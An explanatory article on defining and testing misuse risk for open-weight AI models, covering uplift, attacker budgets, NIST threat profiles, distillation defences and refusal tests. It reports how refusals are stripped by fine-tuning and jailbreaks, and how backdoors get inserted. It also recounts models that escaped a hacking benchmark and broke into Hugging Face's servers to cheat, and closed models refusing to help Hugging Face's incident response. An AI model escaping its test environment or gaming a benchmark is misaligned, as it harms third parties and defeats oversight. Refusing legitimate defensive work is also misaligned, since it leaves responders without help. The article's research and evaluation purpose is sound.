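# Defining and testing misuse risk for open-weight AI models

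## What open weights change about misuse

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, as when a fraud ring uses one to write scam messages. Before publishing a model, a developer has to judge how much it would help people who want to cause harm, because afterwards the developer can neither see what they do with it nor take it back. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that judgement testable, but they disagree on many points.

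### Weights, services and source code

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a model's parameters, also called weights, as the billions of numerical values, adjusted during training, that represent what the model knows. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and puts them through a long series of calculations with the weights. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough hardware can do this on their own premises, even offline.

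The weights of a closed-weight model stay on the company's servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (a channel through which other software reaches the model), so all use passes through a point that the company controls. There the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its usage policy (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). According to CBS News, Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models closed, found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. If the same people had been running a downloaded model, no company would have had accounts to ban.

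The press often uses "open source" loosely to describe downloadable models. Open-source software comes with code that programmers can read to see what the program does and use to rebuild it. Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights in that way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers also keep back the training data and the training pipeline. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes open-weight models, the GLM series. It treats openness as a spectrum that runs from weights alone to weights with data, code and documentation. The missing material matters less for misuse than for science, because an attacker who only wants to use the model needs just the weights, while a researcher who wants to reproduce the training also needs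 the data.

### Filters, retraining and recall

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, whether trained into the model or placed around it. For example, a model can be trained to decline to write scam messages, or a separate program can scan requests for signs of fraud. Companies with closed models rely heavily on separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can ship such filters with open weights too, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable.

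Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, accepts that users can switch filters off, but still rates them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as ready-made parts for firms that build products on the model. Both judgements can be right, because a filter may well stop someone who only knows how to install an app but will do nothing against a programmer.

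Retraining changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data or tasks. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model on its old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same procedure with other data to remove the model's refusals or teach it a harmful skill. Casper and colleagues class it as a form of tampering, along with other alterations such as editing the weights directly or merging two models. Both closed and open models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it normally refuses. Open-weight models are also vulnerable to tampering, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which it brought out harmful behaviour even in models that were relatively safe when released.

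People already do this outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes models with their refusals edited out. The count shows that such models are plentiful, but not how many people use them or how many of those users mean harm.

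The distinction between open and closed models is also not absolute, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. But the company can inspect the training data or close the account, while a publisher of open weights can do neither. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Attempts to build lasting safeguards therefore aim to make them resource-intensive to remove.

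Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning a frontier-sized model takes more computing power and expertise than most individuals have. But only one capable group has to strip the refusals and upload the altered copy. People without that expertise can then download and run it, if they can find the hardware.

Finally, a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 essay on open-weight policy, describes a release with "no undo button."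 Removing a model from its download page slows its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute observes, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

Permanence also changes the purpose of testing before release. The operator of a closed model can treat the test as a first estimate and correct it later using usage logs. The publisher of open weights gets no logs, so an error may go unnoticed, and the publisher could not recall the copies even after noticing it.

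Misuse of open models could do more harm as they catch up with closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "several months". On either figure, a capability that worries the operators of closed models this year is likely to appear in a downloadable model within about a year.

### How much a model helps

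Testers learn little about how much damage a model could help to do by finding that its safeguards are easy to remove, because a weak model is still weak when it no longer refuses requests. They need three more terms to measure that help.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through training, tools, prompts or repeated attempts. A model that fails a programming puzzle on the first try may solve it when the tester gives it twenty tries and a way to run the code. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and when the weights are open, attackers can spend as long as they like improving on the tester's elicitation.

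The baseline is what the attacker could use if the model had not been released; for the fraud ring, that would be translation software, search engines and the models already in circulation. Uplift is the attacker's chance of success with the model minus the chance with the baseline:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

If the ring's campaign would succeed 20% of the time with existing tools and 26% of the time with the new model (both numbers are invented), the uplift is 6 percentage points. Uplift can be near zero even for a very capable model if something equally good is already free, and large for a modest model if nothing comparable exists. Nobody has a good figure for the uplift from open-weight models in general. Casper and colleagues take the risks seriously and list 16 unsolved technical problems, but they write that it is unclear how much risk open-weight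 models add compared with closed ones.

### Harms that are not misuse

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Of these, only malicious use counts as misuse here, and three related kinds of harm are easy to confuse with it.

Open weights make two kinds of accident worse. Tse and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A firm that adapts a model for customer service may therefore end up with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A flaw in a popular open model also passes into the products that other developers build on it, and the original developer cannot make those developers install a fix. Neither problem involves an attacker, so there is no attacker's goal to specify and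 no baseline to subtract.

Models can also act against their instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's account, they were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models acted without malicious intent. Nobody had directed them at Hugging Face, so the break-in caused harm without any person misusing the models.

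Hugging Face, the victim, could not have known that at the time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, treats the intrusion as an attacker's campaign and leaves open whether the attacker used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Whether an incident counts as misuse depends on what people intended, and server logs are poor evidence of intent. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that it does. Loss of control is still covered by the red lines they adopt from a companion framework for frontier AI in general.

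A tampered copy that harms its own users is the hardest case to classify. Open-weight models often pass through many people, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of these people can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Someone intends harm, but the person running the model is the victim. The useful test is to check whether the copy is what it is labelled as, because measuring uplift would not reveal this.

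### What open weights are good for

The features that make misuse of open-weight models hard to control also account for most of their benefits. Outside researchers can examine a model's internals and check the developer's claims. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model near the frontier. Tse and colleagues point out that organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, and control over AI spreads beyond a few firms. Open weights also helped defenders after the July breach. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried closed models behind commercial APIs, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as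 Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own infrastructure, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, nevertheless wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". In the same month, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed part of their case.

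### Where views on testing differ

Two teams can test the same open-weight model for misuse and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because they answered four questions differently before they started measuring.

The published version of an open-weight model has its refusals in place, but a determined attacker will run a version without them. Tse and colleagues want testers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. Developers rarely report having done this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, and only the gpt-oss documentation covered tests of deliberately tampered versions.

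The misuse risk of an open-weight model depends on the attacker. A lone user with a laptop and a team with its own data and computing cluster can do different things with the same weights, and a release makes those weights available to both at once.

Estimates of the misuse risk from releasing a model's weights depend on the baseline. One team may count only what the model lets an attacker do beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Another may count everything the model lets an attacker do, because it holds that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish regardless of what else is available.

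A test result can become outdated after release because the model's surroundings change even though its weights do not. Better fine-tuning methods and tools can draw more capability out of old weights, which raises the danger, while newer models improve the baseline, which lowers the old model's uplift. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each release looked acceptable at the time.

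## Stating misuse as an attacker's goal and means

Nobody can test the claim "this model is unsafe" because it leaves out who is using the model, what they want and what they could do without it. Suppose a tester asks an open-weight model for a hundred scam messages and gets sixty. One reader takes the sixty as proof of danger. Another replies that scammers already have templates, and a third that the messages are worthless to someone who has no way to collect the money. More testing would not settle the argument while those details are missing.

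Computer security researchers avoid this problem by claiming only that an attacker with certain means cannot reach a certain goal. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for programs that classify images. The attacker wanted the program to mislabel a picture and could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Researchers then counted how many pictures the program still labelled correctly. Nobody could dispute that a picture mislabelled after a change within the limit was a failure.

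CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits that work on technology policy, told the US government that misuse of a language model depends on the model's capabilities and also on which malicious people can get it, what they want to do with it, and what computing power and knowledge they have.

### The parts of a specification

A misuse specification is a testable statement of the attacker's goal and means, the baseline, and what counts as success. To decide whether to release a model based on a test result, the developer also needs a maximum acceptable success rate.

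The goal is the harm the attacker wants to cause, described specifically enough that an observer could tell whether it happened. "Steal money from a firm of 200 people" is better than "commit fraud", which is too broad, but the tester still has to decide how far along the attack to measure. A fraud ring must write a convincing message, get it past the firm's filters and move the money before the bank steps in. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps succeed 80%, 50% and 5% of the time, each counted only when the previous step has worked. The whole fraud then succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2% of the time. A model that made every message convincing would raise this to only 2.5%. Testers would report a gain of 20 percentage points from that model if they measured convincing messages, but only half a point if they measured stolen money. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*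 (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, therefore recommends that developers list the whole chain of tasks behind a harm and judge how much the model helps with each one.

The attacker model sets limits on skill, money, time, data, tools and access. The fraud ring, for example, might be three people who cannot program, with $5,000, one month and one rented graphics card. Access is easy to specify when the weights are open, because every attacker has full access. Skill is harder to specify, because even amateurs can download copies with the refusals already removed. A tester who gives them only the official version underestimates them. A highly skilled attacker, like the one OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss, can retrain the model.

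Testers often hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, but the team may have less time or expertise than real attackers. NIST advises developers to compare the team with those attackers and to compensate for any shortfall by giving the team more help or an easier task.

The baseline keeps the people, goal, money and time the same and removes only the model. Any other difference between the two conditions also affects the measured uplift. If volunteers with the model get a week of practice and volunteers with web search get none, the result partly reflects the practice. Experts disagree about which tools belong in the baseline, especially whether to include open models that are already available.

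The success criterion is the observation that will count as reaching the goal, and the tester should set it before the test starts. Testers can easily pick one that doesn't match the goal. CDT and Data & Society mention researchers who measure "deception" by how well a model bluffs at poker, and warn that such measures often fit poorly with how people use the finished product.

The tester must also state how many tries the attacker gets. NIST points out that some hackers can try an attack many times, while others face a closely monitored target and need high accuracy on every attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

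1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an attacker succeeds on 2% of attempts with the model and 1% without it, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 63.6% with the model and 39.5% without it. The uplift is 1 percentage point per attempt but about 24 points per 50-attempt campaign, so a report that gives only "the success rate" is ambiguous.

Finally, someone has to decide how much success is acceptable. If a test shows that the model raises the fraud ring's chance of success by 4 percentage points, the developer still needs a limit to decide whether to publish. The limit can apply to the attacker's chance of success with the model or to the uplift, and a release may pass on one measure and fail on the other. The limit should also depend on the harm. A developer might accept a 4-point rise for petty fraud but only a far smaller one for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The limit is a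 value judgement, so no experiment can determine it, but writing it down before the test stops the developer from choosing it to fit the result.

### One release, three uplifts

In this invented example, testers estimate the uplift from a model that a developer is about to publish. The attacker's chance of achieving the same goal is p with the model and q with the baseline, so the uplift is p − q.

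| Attacker | Baseline | p | q | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Web search | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Skilled team | Web search | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| Skilled team | Existing open model | 35% | 33% | 2 points |

The weights are identical in every row, but the uplift depends on the attacker and the baseline. A developer could truthfully say that the release gives a novice 1 extra point, and a critic could truthfully say that it gives a skilled team 15. The developer could add that the team would have gained 13 of those 15 points from a model that is already available. A reader who saw only the word "uplift" in a report could not tell which comparison it referred to.

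An attacker can be dangerous without gaining much from a model. The skilled team succeeds far more often than the novice, but its gain compared with using the existing open model is only one point larger than the novice's. NIST similarly observes that some actors already have a high chance of carrying out a chemical or biological attack by other routes, so a model adds less for them.

The effect of uplift also depends on how many people might try. If N attackers each make one attempt, the release adds about N × (p − q) successes. With 10,000 novices and 20 skilled teams (also invented numbers), a one-percentage-point uplift for novices adds 100 successes, while a 15-point uplift for the teams adds 3. Which group's added successes matter more depends on how much harm each one does.

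Measuring a small uplift takes many participants. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, they would need about 135 skilled teams in each condition to tell a 35% success rate from 20%. They would need about 3,800 novices in each to tell 3% from 2%, and about 8,800 skilled teams in each to tell 35% from 33%, which is more teams than anyone will recruit. A limit of 1 or 2 percentage points can therefore be clear but impossible in practice to check by direct experiment. Testers often turn instead to proxy evaluations, which are safe tests of a skill thought necessary for the attack. NIST recommends that red teams use proxy tasks at least as easy as the real one, so that failure on the proxy counts as evidence that the real attack would fail.

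### Attacker budgets in research on distillation

Research on distillation, a related problem, shows how precisely testers can describe an attacker. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to closed models don't want competitors to copy those models this way, and researchers have proposed defences that alter the teacher's answers to make them less useful for training. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that earlier researchers had tested these defences against much the same attacker without stating their assumptions about it. This attacker asks each question once and trains on whatever answer comes back.

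One proposal describes the attacker with three items. The query budget, Q, is the number of requests the attacker can send to the teacher. The data budget, D, is the number of different questions the attacker has available. The interface profile, P, covers what the teacher's API accepts, what the provider does to the answers and what the API returns. Q and D are separate because good new questions are hard to produce, whereas repeating an old one takes only another request. Whatever the attacker does on their own computers doesn't count toward either budget.

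Libon and colleagues then re-examined one defence, antidistillation sampling. They used 5,231 school mathematics problems, a teacher model with 7 billion parameters and a student model with 3 billion. By the original measurements, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% but also reduced the teacher's by 20%.

They made the attacker stronger in small steps. With the query budgets unchanged, a simple clean-up of the collected answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the attacker could send at least twice as many requests as there were questions, the student did almost as well as with no defence, at least under the three mildest defence settings. They then changed the interface to let the attacker supply the opening of each answer. The student's accuracy rose by about 5 more percentage points, and with the larger query budgets it recovered nearly all of its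 lost accuracy at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

The baseline in this experiment is the student's accuracy before it has seen any of the teacher's answers. In the original test, the stronger settings of the defence left the student below that baseline. The uplift from distillation was negative, so an attacker would have done better without distillation. The clean-up alone, a small change that took the attacker little effort, reversed this conclusion by making the uplift positive at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

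Libon and colleagues tested one defence on one set of problems with small models, and they were not looking for the strongest possible attack. The result shows that a statement like "the defence works" has no fixed meaning until someone describes the attacker, but not how often other defences would fail in the same way.

Libon and colleagues also advise on choosing the attacker. Budgets should reflect what a real attacker could spend compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. Most earlier tests set the budget by the size of the benchmark, which is a poor guide. The interface should match the product that the defence will protect, and researchers who propose a defence should report results for several attackers. A defence that spoils some answers forces honest customers to ask again, so for one budget the researchers give the attacker as many requests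 per question as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer.

With open weights, the query budget and the interface profile no longer limit the attacker very much, because someone who holds the weights can query the model as often as the hardware allows, with no provider in between. The data budget still matters, because malicious fine-tuning needs examples to train on. The main limits become computing power and skill, which the distillation framework does not count against the attacker. A tester would have to quantify both and vary them as Libon and colleagues vary Q.

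### Threat profiles in the US guideline

NIST AI 800-1 is a voluntary guideline from the US AI Safety Institute for developers of large general-purpose models. It covers deliberate misuse of both open and closed models. Its central tool is the threat profile, which describes a malicious task, who might attempt it, how they could use the model and how harm would follow.

For chemical and biological attacks, NIST separates state from non-state attackers and describes three kinds of the latter: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with roughly doctoral-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each by laboratory experience, available time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI models, including by fine-tuning them on private data. For cyber attacks, the main dimensions are motive and sophistication. One capability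 can require several profiles because, for example, a criminal organisation and a national government would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

Most parts of a misuse specification appear somewhere in the guideline. The threat profile covers the goal and the attacker. For the baseline, NIST tells developers to account for existing models and other tools when they assess risk. The advice on red teams calls for a clearly defined task and a performance metric. But the attacker profiles are less precise than Q and D, and they contain no figures for money, hours or computing power. Two developers could both test "a lone actor with limited expertise" while one pictures a teenager with a phone and the other a biology student with friends in a laboratory.

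NIST has published two public drafts of the guideline. In the first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024), a threat profile had three elements: the capability of concern, the actor and the malicious task. The second, from January 2025, added the chain of tasks and the route to harm. NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists other changes made after more than 70 experts commented. These include more emphasis on marginal risk, revisions to make the guideline more useful to developers of open models, and new appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

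The announcement doesn't mention that NIST dropped a recommendation that matters for specifications. In 2024 NIST advised developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, weighing the model's benefits against its risks, and to deploy the model only if the risk stayed within the threshold. The 2025 draft instead advises them to plan safeguards in proportion to the model's capabilities and consider their organisation's "risk tolerances", with no separate limit for each profile. It also drops the 2024 recommendation that testers state how long red-team results are meant to hold. The newer draft is therefore better on goals, attackers and baselines, but worse on the acceptable success rate. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, lists risk thresholds first among its five requested changes.

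AI 800-1 may never have been finalized. The last event in its entry in the regulation database Digital Policy Alert, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, is the close of comments on 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) covered the earlier draft. A March 2026 update to that article calls the guideline an active initiative, but only as of August 2025. Neither source mentions a final version.

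### The objection that the goals are too vague

Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can be as clear about language models as they were about earlier systems. They argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved from narrow classifiers to general-purpose systems.

The attacker's goal is hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning. Some researchers have counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer was harmless. It is also unclear whether an attack succeeds if the model only repeats harmful text that the attacker typed in. The attacker's means are hard to limit as well. Any prompt might work, and an attacker with the weights can also retrain the model or remove parts of it. The older rules for attacks on image classifiers did not allow such changes, since anyone who can retrain a classifier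 can easily make it fail.

Solving the problem is harder because testers have lost their best method of finding the most damaging attack. With images, a computer could calculate which small changes to the pixels would do the most damage. Text doesn't change in small steps, and Rando and colleagues report that human attackers still do better than automated searches. A tester whose attacks all fail therefore can't be confident that no attack would succeed. The search is harder still for models meant to resist fine-tuning, because the tester has to look for attacks among possible changes to the weights, a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input.

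Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, which makes evaluations less reliable. Attackers may be able to fool the judge too, and a defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score nearly perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. Non-experts aren't much better as judges, because they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

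Rando and colleagues also complain that companies update closed models without notice, so other researchers cannot repeat a test. This part of the objection does not apply to open weights, since a published file stays the same and anyone can repeat the test.

A misuse specification answers part of the remaining objection. A tester who replaces "harmful output" with "money leaves the firm's account" no longer needs a judge to read the text. But testers are often not allowed to test the most observable goals. NIST notes that imitating an attacker realistically can be too dangerous or unethical. Testers then use something safer, such as written instructions that an expert grades, and the expert must again decide what counts as harmful. The objection therefore has more force for biological weapons than for hacking, where a test target can record whether the attacker got in.

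A clear specification does not guarantee that a problem will be solved. The pixel problem had a precise goal, a precise limit and a simple score, yet it is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. Rando and colleagues still recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for research aimed at scientific understanding, because researchers can measure progress and compare methods on them. They accept looser demonstrations when the aim is to expose a real weakness whose harm is clear and immediate. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich co-wrote both this paper and the distillation study, so the two papers do not come from opposing camps.

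### Narrow tests with stated omissions

One reply to the objection is that a narrow specification is still useful if the tester states what it omits. This reply is strongest when a test finds danger. If three amateurs with $5,000 succeed 30% of the time, a richer and more skilled group with the same goal should do at least as well, since it could do what the amateurs did. But if the amateurs fail, the test doesn't show whether experts would fail too. Similarly, Rando and colleagues describe resisting small changes within the pixel limit as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier.

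The floor applies to p but not to uplift. A stronger attacker also does better without the model, so p and q both rise, and the difference between them, which is the uplift, can grow or shrink. The uplift measured on novices is therefore neither a floor nor a ceiling for a skilled team's uplift, so testers can't use it to estimate the skilled team's result. Reporting that the skilled team was left out doesn't help much, because someone still has to test that team to learn its uplift.

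The distillation study shows the harm of leaving omissions unstated. If the defence's developers had written "each question asked once, answers used without clean-up", a company considering the defence could have seen at once that real attackers would not behave like that. Libon and colleagues worry that without such a statement, a defence gives a false sense of security and may keep people from looking for a better one. However, testers can only list the omissions they think of, and an attacker may well use a method they missed.

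The reply is harder to defend when applied to the guideline's own history. NIST's 2024 draft stated that it did not cover bias, discrimination or hallucination (when a model makes things up). CDT and Data & Society objected that people can misuse a model specifically to discriminate, and that fake intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. They argued that a developer who sets discrimination aside will therefore misjudge who gets hurt and which safeguards would help. They also feared that the exclusion would encourage developers to care less about these harms. In 2025 NIST replaced the named exclusions with a statement that the guideline does not address all important risks. The new wording is probably less likely to offend, but readers can no longer see which risks were left out.

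The reply holds for a claim such as "this attacker gains at most 2 points on this goal", but not for a developer's claim that a model is safe because it passed ten such tests, since a general-purpose model has no complete list of goals to test. NIST recognises this difficulty and asks developers to explain why they consider their list of threat profiles adequate, and to plan how they will add to it.

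## Testing the model as released

The simplest way to test an open-weight model for misuse is to download it, change nothing and ask it for help with something harmful. Critics object that a serious attacker will remove its refusals first. Defenders of the test reply that most would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to do that.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Many people who want to cause harm lack the skill to do much more than type a question. For them, the model's default behavior matters more than what an expert could make it do. The same is true of people who have not settled on a plan, such as an angry teenager who asks how to make a weapon and might drop the idea after a refusal. Most ordinary users probably also run the official version, since download pages and hosting companies usually offer it first.

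The test also needs only a few dozen requests and no volunteers, laboratory or fine-tuning, whereas an experiment that could detect a one-point uplift among novices might need thousands of people. Anyone with the same file, settings and requests can repeat it. Comparing developers is easier too, because a tester who leaves the models unchanged doesn't have to worry about having put more effort into modifying one than another.

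A bad result is easy to interpret. If the official download helps someone plan an attack, that finding doesn't depend on whether real attackers could have modified the model.

### How a refusal test works

A refusal test starts with a set of requests that a model ought to decline. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government testing body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, wrote 30 such requests about hacking, each a single message with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave them to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. It then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the results for the one that worked best on each model.

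CAISI then used other language models to grade the answers and reported the compliance rate, which is the share of requests that got a fully compliant answer. It also scored how many relevant keywords each answer contained, because a model can comply with a request without giving any useful information. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to the hacking requests less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might still have received a less useful answer.

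Graders have to read the whole answer. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism in a pilot reported in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Full refusals made up 57% of responses, and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the first sentence would have reported a refusal rate of 72%.

Even a careful grader can mistake a model's willingness to attempt a task for the ability to do it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required building a working attack on a known software flaw, and it never refused. But in a separate capability test on the full set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 earned only 21.4% of the available points. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model that CAISI tested with its external filters switched off, earned 57.2%. CAISI's biology test makes this mistake easier because it scores compliance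 and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer can score as high as a correct one.

Suppose model A answers 80% of harmful requests, but only 10% of those answers would work. Model B answers 20% of requests, and 90% of those answers would work. An attacker would get a working answer to 8% of requests from A and 18% from B, yet a refusal test would rank B as much safer.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so testers should include legitimate ones too. Needless refusals can hinder legitimate work, as in July, when closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

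### How the choice of requests changes the score

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got an apparently opposite result with the same model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

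The Next Web relays these results from a TechCrunch report and does not specify how many tasks there were, or whether SaferAI used Z.ai's online service or ran the weights itself. "None" could mean none of ten tasks or none of a thousand, so the result deserves less weight than CAISI's.

The two findings are nevertheless compatible. CAISI stated no criminal purpose in its ten attack-building tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of those either. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking "in the absence of overtly malicious framing." SaferAI's tasks may well have been more like these ten than like the 30 openly malicious requests. Ten tasks is a small sample, though. A model that refuses 26% of such tasks on average would still refuse none of ten about one time in twenty.

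When Tech Against Terrorism presented an otherwise identical request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Lying about one's purpose takes no technical skill, so a test that uses only openly malicious requests measures only the help available to attackers who reveal their intent.

The refusal rate also depends on the mix of topics in the test set. The models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of firearms. If nine-tenths of a test set concerned explosives and the rest concerned the other three topics, the same models would refuse about 75% of requests. If the proportions were reversed, they would refuse about 38%. Developers can therefore compare refusal rates only if they use the same requests, and a single average can hide a topic on which the model refuses few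 requests.

### What an unskilled user can get

CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek gives the starkest result for an attacker who can copy and paste a jailbreak. It compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

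A gap of 86 points is too large to explain by a few oddly worded requests. However, NIST's announcement is hardly neutral, since it quotes the US Commerce Secretary's claim that the report shows "American AI dominates". That does not make the figure wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. Anyone with the weights and a comparable set of requests can do so.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot simulated an attacker who did even less, sending one question in English with no jailbreak and no second attempt. About a third of the responses still gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. The pilot judged only the text of the answers and did not measure whether they raised anyone's chance of carrying out an attack. But it does show that a person with no skill can get past the refusals of many models by simply asking.

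The organisation calls its results a conservative floor, partly because the pilot covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. A single attempt also understates what a persistent amateur can get by rewording a request and asking again, even though a model that has refused one wording will probably refuse similar ones.

The pilot is less reliable as a ranking of models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax, and two Mistral models ranked near the bottom. The testers graded almost 2,500 responses, or roughly 90 per model if they divided them evenly. With so few responses, chance alone could shift a model's compliance rate by about ten points in either direction, so small differences in rank mean little. The broader finding, that whether a model was open did not predict how safe it was, is more believable, at least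 for models with their safety training intact.

CAISI's comparison between countries has a different weakness. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the testers ran the Chinese models on their own servers without added filters, as someone running the models themselves would. They tested the American models with the filters the public encounters. This fairly compares what users get, but not how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because the American filters may account for part of the difference. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. An unskilled user is more likely to open a website than to run GLM-5.2 on rented servers, so a test meant to represent such users should include the hosted versions.

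CAISI does not always measure refusals either. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but reported no refusal rates. The evaluation shows that the model is more capable than its predecessors, but not whether it still complies with nearly every malicious request after a common jailbreak.

### Why a good score sets no upper limit

An attacker who holds the weights can use the released version or any altered one, whichever helps more, so the released version sets a minimum for the help available. A dangerous result holds even if nobody modifies the model, but a reassuring one applies only to people who use it unmodified. For this reason, CAISI, which did not test any version with the refusals removed, calls its safeguard results "a lower bound".

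Tech Against Terrorism's pilot included two open-weight models that other people had already stripped of their safety training. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. Full refusals made up 57% of responses across all 27 models in the pilot, but that figure includes the two stripped models, so it doesn't show how they behaved before the change. Still, the model that complied with every request almost certainly kept little or none of its safety training.

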